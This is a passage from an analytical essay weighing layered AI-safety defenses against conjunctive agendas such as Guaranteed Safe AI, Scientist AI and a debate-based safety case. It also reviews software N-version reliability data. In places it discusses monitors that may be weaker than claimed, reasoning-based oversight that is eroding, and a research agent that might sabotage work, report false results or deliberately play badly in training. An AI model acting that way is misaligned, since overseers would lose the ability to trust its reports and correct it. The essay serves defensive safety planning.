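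Coral answers that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are a million to one, good advice might make success five times as likely, which would bring the odds to 200,000 to one and the chance of success "from 0.0% to 0.0%". But if a project starts with a 15% chance, Coral thinks it could make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30% or 80%. If the same advice multiplied this project's odds by five, its chance would rise from 15% to about 47%. That gain of 32 points is about 80,000 times the gain for the million-to-one project.

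The dialogue is about a company's security, though Coral suggests that the lesson might hold wherever a complex system has to withstand strong pressure to find its weaknesses. If we apply it to AI safety, it conflicts with the formula for partial defenses, in which each defense leaves the same fraction of the risk whatever the starting point. Here is what happens if a defense multiplies the odds of a good outcome by five:

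| Risk before | Risk after | Fraction of the risk left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.24 |
| 85% | 53% | 0.63 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.996 |

The two descriptions nearly agree when the risk is low but diverge as catastrophe becomes almost certain. In Coral's view, the baseline risk matters a great deal in choosing between strategies, because the same defense would have completely different value for someone who puts the risk from advanced AI at 20% and someone who puts it at 99.9%. Much of the disagreement about layers may come from different estimates of this risk.

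Nobody knows how high the risk is, however. If a funder gives equal weight to a 20% risk and a 99.9% risk, the defense lowers the risk by 15.2 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second, or 7.8 on average. The possibility that the situation is hopeless therefore cuts the value of the defense only roughly in half. Coral warns against the similar-sounding habit of assuming that things are easier than they seem because otherwise one can't win. A person who makes several unlikely assumptions like that soon plans for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Averaging avoids this because it gives the hopeless case its full weight.

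The threshold also depends on how bad a failure would be. A commenter who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy pointed out that banks get by with much weaker security than experts recommend because they lose a small, fairly predictable amount each year and can repay their customers. Coral likewise accepts shipping software first and fixing it later when its failure wouldn't break anything important. Modest defenses are worthwhile where every failure is tolerable and people can learn from it, but they have to work the first time if the first failure could be irreversible.

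Coral's argument applies just as much to ambitious programs, since early money spent on a four-part agenda also leaves its chance of success near zero. Coral advises Amber to find a project led by someone who takes the problem seriously, rather than to pick a more ambitious security technique. In AI safety, that is closer to changing who builds AI, or how fast, than to choosing between two kinds of research.

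### Limits that any strategy would meet

Some of the floor would remain even if a conjunctive agenda succeeded completely. One reason is "bottlenecking", as Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne call it in *AI Safety*. Every safety measure depends on fallible people and equipment, as Dung and Mai also noted, and these can realistically be only so reliable. If they fail once in 200 cases, even a flawless design that depends on them fails at least that often.

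This narrows the relative gap between the two strategies. In the running example, the completed agenda left a 1% risk and an unlimited number of layers might leave 2%. If people and equipment add half a percentage point to both, the totals become 1.5% and 2.5%. Investing in more reliable people and equipment would help either strategy.

Cappelen and colleagues add that each step toward near-perfect safety is harder than the last, because safety needs precise control, while a powerful system can do damage without being precise. They compare this to darts, where hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye may be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. They also consider using stronger AI to build stronger safeguards, but argue that even if safety and danger were evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes exceed safety, and one such moment might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

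They make these points in defense of a much stranger conclusion, that safety measures can be worse than useless. They compare such measures to giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall, which only makes the climber fall from higher up. If an AI system is certain to fail disastrously eventually, and becomes more dangerous as it gets more powerful, then a safeguard that postpones the first disaster makes that disaster worse. They offer this as a puzzle, and ask readers who find the conclusion repugnant to say which premise is false.

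When the puzzle is applied to layered defenses, its weak premise is that they are certain to fail. If today's defenses give people time to develop better ones or decide to stop, then postponing a disaster may prevent it. The danger described in the puzzle is still real, though. A stack that works well for a while can suppress small failures that people would have learned from, and so encourage them to build more powerful systems behind the same defenses.

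### What keeps current systems safe

Today's AI systems may be safe largely because they aren't yet able to defeat the layers of defense around them. Some evidence for this comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' claims about their risks. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training.

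They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and thought its report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review is limited as evidence because it was fairly light, covered only one company, and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, without examining the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change. Even so, the reviewers had more information than the public, and Anthropic's own argument points in the same direction. The first claim in that argument is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. The first two limitations it lists are that this claim could be wrong and that relevant capabilities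 might change suddenly as models grow.

If the reviewers are right, the limited ability of current systems prevents the most important shared cause of failure, which the defenders of layers wanted to prevent through deliberate restrictions. But developers haven't chosen this limit, and they are working to remove it. The layers' record so far therefore comes mostly from systems that couldn't have defeated all the layers at once, and is weak evidence of how the layers would do against systems that could.

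The protection may already be shrinking. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had much more access to private data and considered whether Anthropic's models could speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Oversight that relies on reading a model's written reasoning is weakening too.

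Models that can do a larger share of AI research could also help people find better defenses, as OscarD hopes. Whether that help comes before the models become dangerous depends on noticing when their limited ability no longer keeps people safe, and the reviewers doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably detect a rise in risk.

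## Judging an agenda that needs every part

Partial defenses of the same kinds can lower the risk only to a floor, and no practical number of tests can show that a risk is very small. Some researchers hope to get past both limits by proving mathematically that a system is safe. Their best-known program, Guaranteed Safe AI, is a conjunctive agenda because it needs three parts, and the guarantee disappears if any one of them fails.

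*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined the program. Its 17 authors, who include Bengio, Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, argue that tests can find failures but can't rule them out. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The authors want AI to develop as bridge building did. About a quarter of the bridges from the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later helped engineers bring the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

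### The three parts

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It has to cover every effect that matters for safety and be conservative where it can't predict something exactly.

The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. It has to match what people mean by safety closely enough that a system searching hard for solutions can't satisfy the wording and still do harm.

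The *verifier* uses the world model to work out the consequences of the AI's output and checks them against the specification. It has to produce a proof that the output complies, or at least a trustworthy upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part from weak to strong. A weak world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, a stronger one has been fully audited by human experts, and a still stronger one has been proved consistent with the laws of physics. Specifications range from none at all to a complete encoding of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for a person to read, and only the top three of the eleven verifier levels would give a strong guarantee.

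The AI system itself can remain a black box. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small modern model is far too large to prove things about. Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, largely agreed in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, but replied that the program verifies what the AI proposes to do, not the model itself.

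### One small deployment

Both sides of the debate use the example of a machine that makes DNA to order. Suppose a laboratory wants an AI system to send requests to such a machine without a person checking each one. Steve Omohundro, another of the authors, suggests putting a *gatekeeper*, a small trusted program, between the AI and the machine. It could work like this:

1. A biosafety board draws up a list of approved sequences. The specification is that the machine never makes a sequence that isn't on the list.
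2. Engineers write the world model. It describes which molecule the machine builds in response to each command, how often it makes mistakes, and how attackers could reach it. Suppose the engineers assume that attackers can reach it only through the network.
3. The AI requests a sequence and supplies a proof that, according to the world model, the request meets the specification.
4. The verifier checks the proof, and the machine runs only if the proof is valid.
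5. A monitor compares the machine's behavior with the model's predictions and shuts it down if they diverge.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, so the checker may be simple enough to contain no faults.

Without the world model, the verifier could prove only that the software sends commands for approved sequences. If the machine misread a command, the proof would still be correct, but the machine would make the wrong DNA. Without the specification, engineers could predict what the machine would make, but there would be nothing to prove. Without the verifier, the laboratory would have to trust the AI's requests or test a sample of them, which brings back the limits of testing.

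Even with all three parts in place, the guarantee has limits. If someone opens the case and rewires the machine, the proof no longer applies, because the engineers assumed that attacks would come only through the network. If the board mistakenly approves a dangerous sequence, the machine will make it even though the proof is valid.

### Four questions for a funder

Four questions help in judging an agenda of this kind:

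1. What exactly does the guarantee cover?
2. Which part has the least support?
3. Could the result arrive before the systems it is meant for?
4. Would developers pay its safety tax?

In the payoff formula for conjunctive agendas, the answer to the first question determines the share of risk that success would remove, and the other answers determine the chance of success.

### What the guarantee covers

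A proof of safety holds only to the extent that the world model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the gap. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that someone has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the model is wrong once in 10,000 steps and the system acts once a minute. The guaranteed probability falls to about 90% after 17 hours and 37% after a week. To keep it at 99% for a year, the model could be wrong at most about once in 50 million steps.

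Nobody can prove that last figure, because it is a claim about the world. If engineers had only tests to support it, they would need about 150 million error-free comparisons between the model and reality, by the same arithmetic that limits the testing of safeguards. With a proof, therefore, much of the evidence needed is about the model instead of the AI system. That can be worthwhile where the model uses well-established physics, which is supported by much more evidence than one project's tests.

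Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest issuing guarantees for short periods, after which the system must pass verification again or shut down. The total number of steps stays the same, but the monitor has a chance to detect a bad model before each new period begins.

The program would cover only some uses of AI. Ammann thinks it suits areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't expect it to produce safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. Ammann aims it at systems that are dangerous to interact with directly but can't discover new physical principles by simulation. It would help with more capable systems only indirectly, through more secure infrastructure and through agreements whose parties can check each other's claims.

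Hatfield-Dodds complained in a comment on Ammann's post that advocates talk about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that the program is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. A narrow version of the program has a fair chance of success but would remove a small share of the risk, while a broad version would remove more but is much less likely to succeed. A funder can easily overestimate the value of both by combining the broad version's benefit with the narrow version's chance of success.

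*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) shows how much a correct proof can leave out. Engineers formally verified that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars had no internal bugs of certain kinds. Historically, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounted for about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

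### Whether the world model can be accurate enough

Dickson mainly objects that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, but the most worrying AI threats involve human bodies and minds that nobody can model precisely. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus could take years to show all its effects.

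Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being precise, as long as it is cautious. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. Ammann argues that to guarantee a virus can't infect people, scientists would only have to show that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, not simulate a body. Ammann concedes that this test would also reject some helpful gene therapies, and that the full plan is beyond current abilities.

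The disagreement is largely about how much usefulness is lost by making models cautious. Hatfield-Dodds thinks it "risible" to claim that models can be cautious enough to trust and still precise enough to be useful. People are the hardest to model. Dalrymple and colleagues would define a set of behaviors a person might show and require the system to be safe for all of them. Almost no system would pass if the set were wide. For example, a self-driving car that had to be safe whatever other drivers did could never drive. But a narrow set may leave out what people would do under the influence of a manipulative AI. One critic asked Ammann how anyone would build a cautious model of human psychology, and the question still needs an answer.

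The proponents also reply, more generally, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least states them openly. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks only Guaranteed Safe AI has this problem, but it doesn't make an accurate model more likely.

The other argument is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of one plan that works, while the defender's model has to cover every way things could go wrong, and people have to be able to audit it.

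### Proving the wrong property

A specification can also be wrong, and proving that a system meets a wrong specification does not make the system safe. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Because "harm" is vague, engineers often use a measurable substitute that correlates with harm in ordinary situations. A powerful system that optimizes against the substitute may find situations where it causes harm that the substitute does not measure.

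A commenter on Dickson's post explained why some properties are much harder to state than others. Programmers can specify what their own software should do and, with effort, prove that it meets the specification. Proving that the software harms nothing else is much harder, because it might send a series of innocent-looking requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. Ruling that out would require writing down every such danger in advance.

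The DNA example shows why the choice of property to prove matters. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both ridiculed the idea of proving that a sequence is harmless to people. Omohundro answered that nobody had proposed an automatic judge of harm, only a machine that can't make anything off the approved list. That is true of the simple gatekeeper, but the 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, also gives the example of an AI that verifies whether a sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a set limit. As the critics said, this is far beyond current biology, though the approved list is feasible. The list is safe only if the board's judgment is good, and the proof does nothing to ensure that it is.

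In reply to the general objection, Ammann argues that a specification doesn't have to capture all human values, only which situations a system must stay out of. In some designs it can be even simpler, because engineers prove only that an advanced controller never goes anywhere a simple backup controller can't recover from. Ammann adds that AI tools can search for surprising cases that a draft specification allows, and that outsiders can criticize the specification because it is explicit.

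These replies are persuasive for mistakes that people would recognize if they saw them. They are much less persuasive for dangers that nobody has thought of, because a proof can almost eliminate the chance that a known danger gets through without reducing the risk from an unknown one. Partial defenses are also weak against unknown dangers.

Dickson also notes that a buyer can't easily tell whether a physical machine is the one described in the proof. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. The problem was still listed as an open challenge in May 2026, when Ammann set out a new plan for the British program in *Safeguarded AI*.

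### ARIA's program and the question of timing

The best record of how such an agenda fares is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will end in late 2027. The original plan had three parts: tools for modeling and proof, machine learning to use those tools, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. If the program succeeded, it was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

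In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ordinary models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the money would have paid for should soon exist anyway. ARIA put the money into the tools instead. It then dropped the next round of funding for physical applications and shifted to cybersecurity. According to ARIA, AI progress had disproved the plan's assumption that the riskiest AI might never become openly available. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

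The new plan concentrates on verified software. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the agency's call that closed in July 2026 offered £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team building security software, and £2 million to £3 million to a team that would attack that software. By December ARIA was accepting proposals continuously, for work in eight-week cycles.

This narrower goal has a good precedent. In an American military research program, formally verified software on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. The labor of writing the proofs limited this approach, and AI can now reduce that labor.

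No technical part of ARIA's program has failed, but it has become less likely that anyone would route powerful AI through a gatekeeper. The program's original promise depends on that routing as much as on the technical parts. Fast AI progress has also brought the deadline closer while making the proofs easier.

Funders can learn from ARIA's decisions to avoid paying for a part that others will supply anyway, and to check what would still be useful if the full goal became unreachable. Dalrymple and colleagues had predicted that modest products, such as verified sensors and remote shutoff switches, would be useful even if the most ambitious proposals weren't feasible. ARIA could change direction with little loss because its tools are useful on their own. But more secure software is a partial defense, so the program now has a better chance of achieving a smaller goal.

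Hatfield-Dodds called Guaranteed Safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Defenders replied that the paper was less than a year old. It is now more than two years old, and ARIA's main demonstrations are still to come.

### Who would pay the safety tax

Dalrymple and colleagues expect guarantees to cost less with each use, because a company could reuse a good specification and a good verifier for new models at little extra cost. By contrast, it has to repeat its tests for each new model.

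This leaves out what is lost on tasks that a gatekeeper can't approve. Hatfield-Dodds expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicit, verifiable software at the tasks machine learning does best, so someone still has to handle the risk from using it for them. Another critic asked Ammann what share of economically valuable work the method could cover. That share is probably the best single measure of the method's safety tax. A company that sells a general assistant would lose most of its product, while a grid operator that now needs a person to approve every automated decision might save money.

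In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes outlawing AI with broad human-level ability unless its developer can state quantitative limits on the risk, much as governments bar the sale of drugs without such evidence. This plan depends on legislation, and ARIA's retreat from gatekeepers suggests that its staff don't expect the necessary agreement soon.

### What AI-written proofs change

Dickson accepted in 2024 that AI would probably help prove theorems, and Omohundro relayed forecasts that AI would reach the level of a human PhD by 2026. In a reply to critics, Ammann cited as evidence of progress that AI success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal proofs, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the company Axiom Math published one for the classification of finite simple groups, among the longest proofs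 in mathematics.

These results make the verifier the strongest of the three parts, at least for proving precise statements. They provide much less evidence about the other two. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Anyone can check that the computer's version states the right theorem, and the theorem doesn't have to describe the outside world. But "This system will not harm anyone" has no agreed formal version, and whether it is true depends on the world.

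The table uses illustrative percentages to show the effect on the product of probabilities. The last column applies the payoff formula to the earlier baseline risk of 20%, assuming complete success would remove 95% of it.

| Situation | World model succeeds | Specification succeeds | Proving succeeds | All three succeed | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak proving | 30% | 30% | 20% | 1.8% | 19.7% |
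| Strong proving | 30% | 30% | 95% | 8.6% | 18.4% |
| Perfect proving | 30% | 30% | 100% | 9.0% | 18.3% |
| Weak proving, better model and specification | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5.0% | 19.1% |
| Strong proving, better model and specification | 50% | 50% | 95% | 23.8% | 15.5% |

Strong proving makes success almost five times as likely, but improving it further adds almost nothing, because the other two parts cap the chance of success at 9%. Its main effect is to make work on those parts more valuable. Raising both from 30% to 50% lowers the risk by 0.6 points when proving is weak and by 2.9 points when it is strong. A funder who rejected research on world models and specifications in 2024 because nobody could have produced the proofs should reconsider it.

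The table leaves out whether the agenda finishes in time and whether developers adopt the result. If each has an independent 40% chance, the 8.6% in the second row falls to 1.4%, and the 23.8% in the last row falls to 3.8%. Better proofs don't make developers more willing to use a gatekeeper, although a verifier that takes little compute would lower the safety tax.

AI might also improve the weak parts directly. Ammann expects it to help experts write models and find gaps in specifications, while keeping the results open to human audit. Dickson doubted that it would help much with modeling before superintelligence. The proofs of 2026 don't settle this, because an AI gets immediate, exact feedback on a proof but not on a model of the world. Ammann's 2026 plan predicts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and ARIA is funding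 ways for people to audit them. Easier proofs also carry a risk, because a company could soon present an impressive, valid proof of a property that hardly matters.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which would have one component that generates theories to explain what it observes and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it.

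In June 2026 a team led by Bengio published a formal argument for its safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) summarizes the design. Training teaches the system to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains human writing without adopting the writers' goals. Training rewards it only for how well its theories explain the evidence, never for the results of its answers, so it has no incentive to choose an answer for its effects. Serious harm would take coordinated dishonesty across many answers, which the training would penalize. The team argues that, under stated conditions, training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

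The argument addresses only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. LawZero says it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or more capable agents that use the predictor as a component. Honest mistakes matter because LawZero wants the system to judge whether other AI systems' actions are harmful and block those that are, and an honest guardrail can still approve an action that leads to a disaster it failed to foresee.

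The weakest part of the safety argument is its reliance on the predictor being accurate. That depends on assumptions about how people build and train the predictor and how well it handles new situations, and there is little direct evidence for these yet. Dung and Mai's worry that goals might emerge without anyone rewarding them also applies here, since the lack of an incentive in training doesn't prove that the trained system has no goals. Encouragingly, the team proposes experiments to test its assumptions, so a funder could learn early if one of them is false.

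Time is now a bigger obstacle than money for LawZero. It began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026 for training and evaluating core components, and in September LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany, some of which will pay for a Berlin office. But LawZero was still working on components in mid-2026, and forecasters increasingly expect AI that outperforms the best human researchers within a year or two.

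**Safety tax.** LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true for predictions, but customers also want agents that act, and Dung and Mai expected a Scientist AI to be less capable than ordinary models. Using it as a guardrail would reduce the safety tax, because a company could keep its own agent and add only the checking. The public money fits Dung and Mai's suggestion that governments fund what private laboratories won't.

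### The debate safety case

A conjunctive agenda can also consist of claims. Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline an argument that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company won't sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. It depends on four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debate, which includes not deliberately playing badly during training.
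2. Being good at debate means that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent won't become much less honest while in use, because training continues.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

If the four claims were independent and each had a 90% chance of being true, there would be a 66% chance that all four were true. At 80% each, the chance would be 41%. So a safety case can be weak overall even if each step looks convincing.

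The guarantee is deliberately limited to research work, where one false result seldom causes a catastrophe. It would not cover an agent whose first bad action could be irreversible. The second claim has the least support, because it links success in a game to honesty in general. The experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* address only part of that link, whether debate helps a judge. The sketch does have an advantage over the other two programs on timing and cost, because developers could add debate to the training they already do and might adopt it quickly if it works.

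*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases in general for departing from the practice they borrow from. In aviation and nuclear power, engineers use a safety case to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life, while AI researchers have tended to write one after development to justify a release. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than most, since its argument determines how developers train the agent and requires them to keep training it while it is in use. If the second claim turned out to be only partly true, developers would lose their case that the agent is safe but still have a training method that makes some lies harder to get away with.

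## Choosing between one strong defense and several weaker ones

On a fixed budget, adding a defense weakens the others, because the money and people for it come from the existing ones. The earlier calculations left this out. If a laboratory with thirty engineers puts ten on each of three monitors, each monitor will be worse than a single one built by all thirty.

Software engineers have argued about this choice for decades. Their usual example is *two-out-of-three voting*, in which the system uses the answer that at least two of three programs give. Knight and Leveson quote a suggestion by Avizienis that combining incompletely tested versions of a program might cut costs while raising reliability.

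Airbus used software versions written by separate teams in the flight controls of the A320 and its successors, while Boeing decided against this for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues explain in their 2001 review that separate teams would have required limits on conversations between software engineers and system engineers, and those conversations catch mistakes in the requirements.

### Several ordinary programs or one excellent one

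The best-known argument for splitting the effort is Hatton's *N-version design versus one good version* (1997). Hatton accepted that separately written programs tend to fail together, but concluded that several in parallel were still much more reliable than one built by the best available methods, especially where failures are expensive. Under this argument, voting among three ordinary versions is the better buy if it reduces failures by a larger factor than spending the same money on improving one version would. Hatton expected the advantage of voting to grow as programs became more reliable.

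Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked that expectation against data from two experiments. In the first, which used Knight and Leveson's 27 missile programs, the average program failed on 698 of a million inputs, and groups of three that decided by majority vote failed on 37 on average. Voting cut the failure rate 19-fold, but it would have cut it about 480-fold if the three programs had been equally good and had failed independently.

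To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst programs one at a time and recalculated. To imitate a worse process, they removed the best ones. The table gives some of the results in failures per million inputs.

| Programs removed | Average single program | Average trio | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 18 | 1,955 | 243 | 8-fold |
| Best 12 | 1,246 | 104 | 12-fold |
| Best 6 | 902 | 60 | 15-fold |
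| None | 698 | 37 | 19-fold |
| Worst 4 | 191 | 26 | 7-fold |
| Worst 8 | 83 | 4.7 | 18-fold |
| Worst 12 | 31 | 1.3 | 25-fold |
| Worst 15 | 17 | 0.2 | 92-fold |

Voting generally helped more as the programs improved, as Hatton expected, but the improvement dips sharply in the middle. Removing only the worst program halved the average failure rate and cut the improvement from 19-fold to 11-fold. Much of the benefit of voting in this experiment was therefore protection against one unusually bad program. The 92-fold figure at the bottom is based on very few failures.

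The NASA-led experiment with 20 programs pointed the other way. The researchers tested the programs under six conditions, some of which simulated broken sensors. Here are the failures per million inputs, starting with the condition that had the fewest.

| Average single program | Average trio | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2-fold |
| 73 | 17 | 4-fold |
| 83 | 17 | 5-fold |
| 472 | 140 | 3-fold |
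| 6,387 | 100 | 64-fold |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12-fold |

In these data, voting tended to help less where the programs were more reliable. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that the trend can go either way, that it is very hard to predict which, and that Hatton's general claim is therefore not trustworthy. They conceded that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. The two sets of figures also reflect different changes. Removing programs changes the quality of the programmers' work, while breaking a sensor makes the same programs' task harder. Hatton's claim was about the quality of the work, so the missile data are the closer test.

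Trios also varied widely around the average. According to Bishop, between 60% and 80% of the NASA trios corrected every failure, depending on the condition, but a tenth cut failures by 20% or less. A developer builds only one trio and can't tell beforehand how well it will work. In a later flight-control experiment with a more disciplined process and fewer shared faults, the average trio was about 13 times as reliable as a single program.

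Some argue that better engineering of a single version would work as well as building several diverse versions, at lower cost, while others reply that nobody has proved this. Popov and Strigini observe in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that the two camps can't settle their dispute rationally until they agree on how to estimate the benefit of diversity in a given situation.

### The experiment repeated with AI programmers

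AI has made extra versions of a program much easier to produce. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original requirements to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they asked for, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case acceptance test, and they ran those 48 on a million inputs.

The programs failed together 3.7 times as often as would be expected if their failures were independent. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. But one program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures, and the gain from voting would look modest.

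Voting was excellent protection against that kind of program, and the worst trio failed 419 times. But voting did almost nothing about the most common mistake. One part of the task asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs, and at the 95th percentile a trio was hardly better than a single program, with 419 failures against 429.

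Spending a little of the budget on clarifying that one requirement and testing for the mistake might have helped more than any number of extra versions. Comparing versions has another benefit, because a disagreement between two programs shows the developer where to look, but it can't reveal a mistake that all of them make.

### When a third of the effort is enough

The strongest argument for concentrating effort came from the computer scientist Lui Sha. Sha (2001), in *Using simplicity to control complexity*, questioned the common belief that diversity makes software robust. University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on Sha's own, sets out the model. It starts from three observations: complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first ones, and every budget is finite. A formula that fits the first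 two is:

R = e^(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a program runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort spent on it, and k is a constant. Doubling the effort halves the failure rate. With a fixed budget, a developer who wants three versions can give each only a third of the effort. That triples the failure rate, so each version has a reliability of R³, where R is now the reliability of a single version built with the whole budget.

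Three versions with reliability r, voting, work if all three work or exactly two do. If they fail independently, the probability of that is r³ + 3r²(1 − r), or 3r² − 2r³. Putting R³ in place of r, voting beats the single version if:

3R⁶ − 2R⁹ > R

This holds only if R is above about 0.956, so dividing the budget among three voting versions is better only if spending it all on one version would make that version at least about 96% reliable.

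Voting is a demanding arrangement because it needs two versions to work. If one is enough, as when any of three monitors can block a dangerous action, the three fail only if all of them fail. The condition becomes:

(1 − R³)³ < 1 − R

The two sides are equal when R³ + R = 1, because then 1 − R³ = R and R³ = 1 − R. The solution is R ≈ 0.682, so splitting the budget three ways is better if a single defense funded by all of it would work more than about 68% of the time. The threshold is about 62% for a two-way split and about 75% for a five-way split.

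The table gives the chance of failure for each arrangement.

| One version with the whole budget | Each version with a third of it | Three versions, voting | Three versions, any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 95.7% | 67.0% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 72.8% | 28.4% |
| 10% | 27.1% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.26% | 0.003% |

The model's thresholds leave more room for diversity than people usually conclude from it. The slides conclude that redundancy "does not win", and programmer Lee Pike's *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* summarizes Sha's answer as almost always favoring one version, even if the bugs are uncorrelated. But critical software is often far more than 96% reliable over a short period. The formula treats a version that has failed once as lost for the rest of the mission, so reliability falls as the mission gets longer. A single version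 that runs for an average of 1,000 hours between failures would beat three voting versions on missions longer than about 45 hours and lose to them on shorter ones.

By Sha's formula, when failures are rare, tripling the effort on one program should cut its failures about threefold, so three ordinary programs are worth the effort only if voting cuts failures by more than that. Knight and Leveson's 19-fold improvement is far above this benchmark. Five of the six NASA conditions also exceed it, one of them barely, and the AI programmers' trios almost exactly match it. In an older commercial experiment described in Littlewood and colleagues' review, a second version prevented about 70% of the first version's failures. Doubling the effort on one version should prevent only 50%, so diversity was better there too.

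### Why the shape of the returns matters

These results depend on failures falling in inverse proportion to effort. Something like this is plausible for debugging, because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, so later faults are harder to find and fixing them matters less. In one large study of IBM software, a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. When returns diminish this steeply, the last two-thirds of the effort improves one version only slightly and may do more elsewhere.

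If instead each unit of effort on a defense removed the same fraction of the remaining risk, splitting effort among independent defenses would make no difference. For example, if each unit removed 20% of the remaining risk, three units would leave about 51% of the original risk, whether they all went to one defense or one went to each of three. If the defenses shared any failures, concentrating effort on one would be better.

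At the other extreme, the first part of the effort may achieve almost nothing, because a team has to understand a problem before it can build a useful safeguard against it. Sha's formula includes this effect, which is why splitting does so badly at the top of the table. If the whole effort would produce a defense that works 30% of the time, a third of it would produce one that works 3% of the time, and three of those together would work 8% of the time.

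### How shared failures raise the threshold

The thresholds so far assume that versions fail independently, which the experiments contradict. The next table instead uses the beta-factor model, in which a given share of each version's failures is common to all three. The last two columns give the reliability a single version must reach before splitting its budget among three versions helps.

| Share of failures in common | Threshold, any one enough | Threshold, voting |
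|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 95.6% |
| 10% | 70.3% | 96.3% |
| 20% | 73.6% | 97.4% |
| 30% | 80.4% | 99.2% |
| 40% | Splitting never pays | Splitting never pays |

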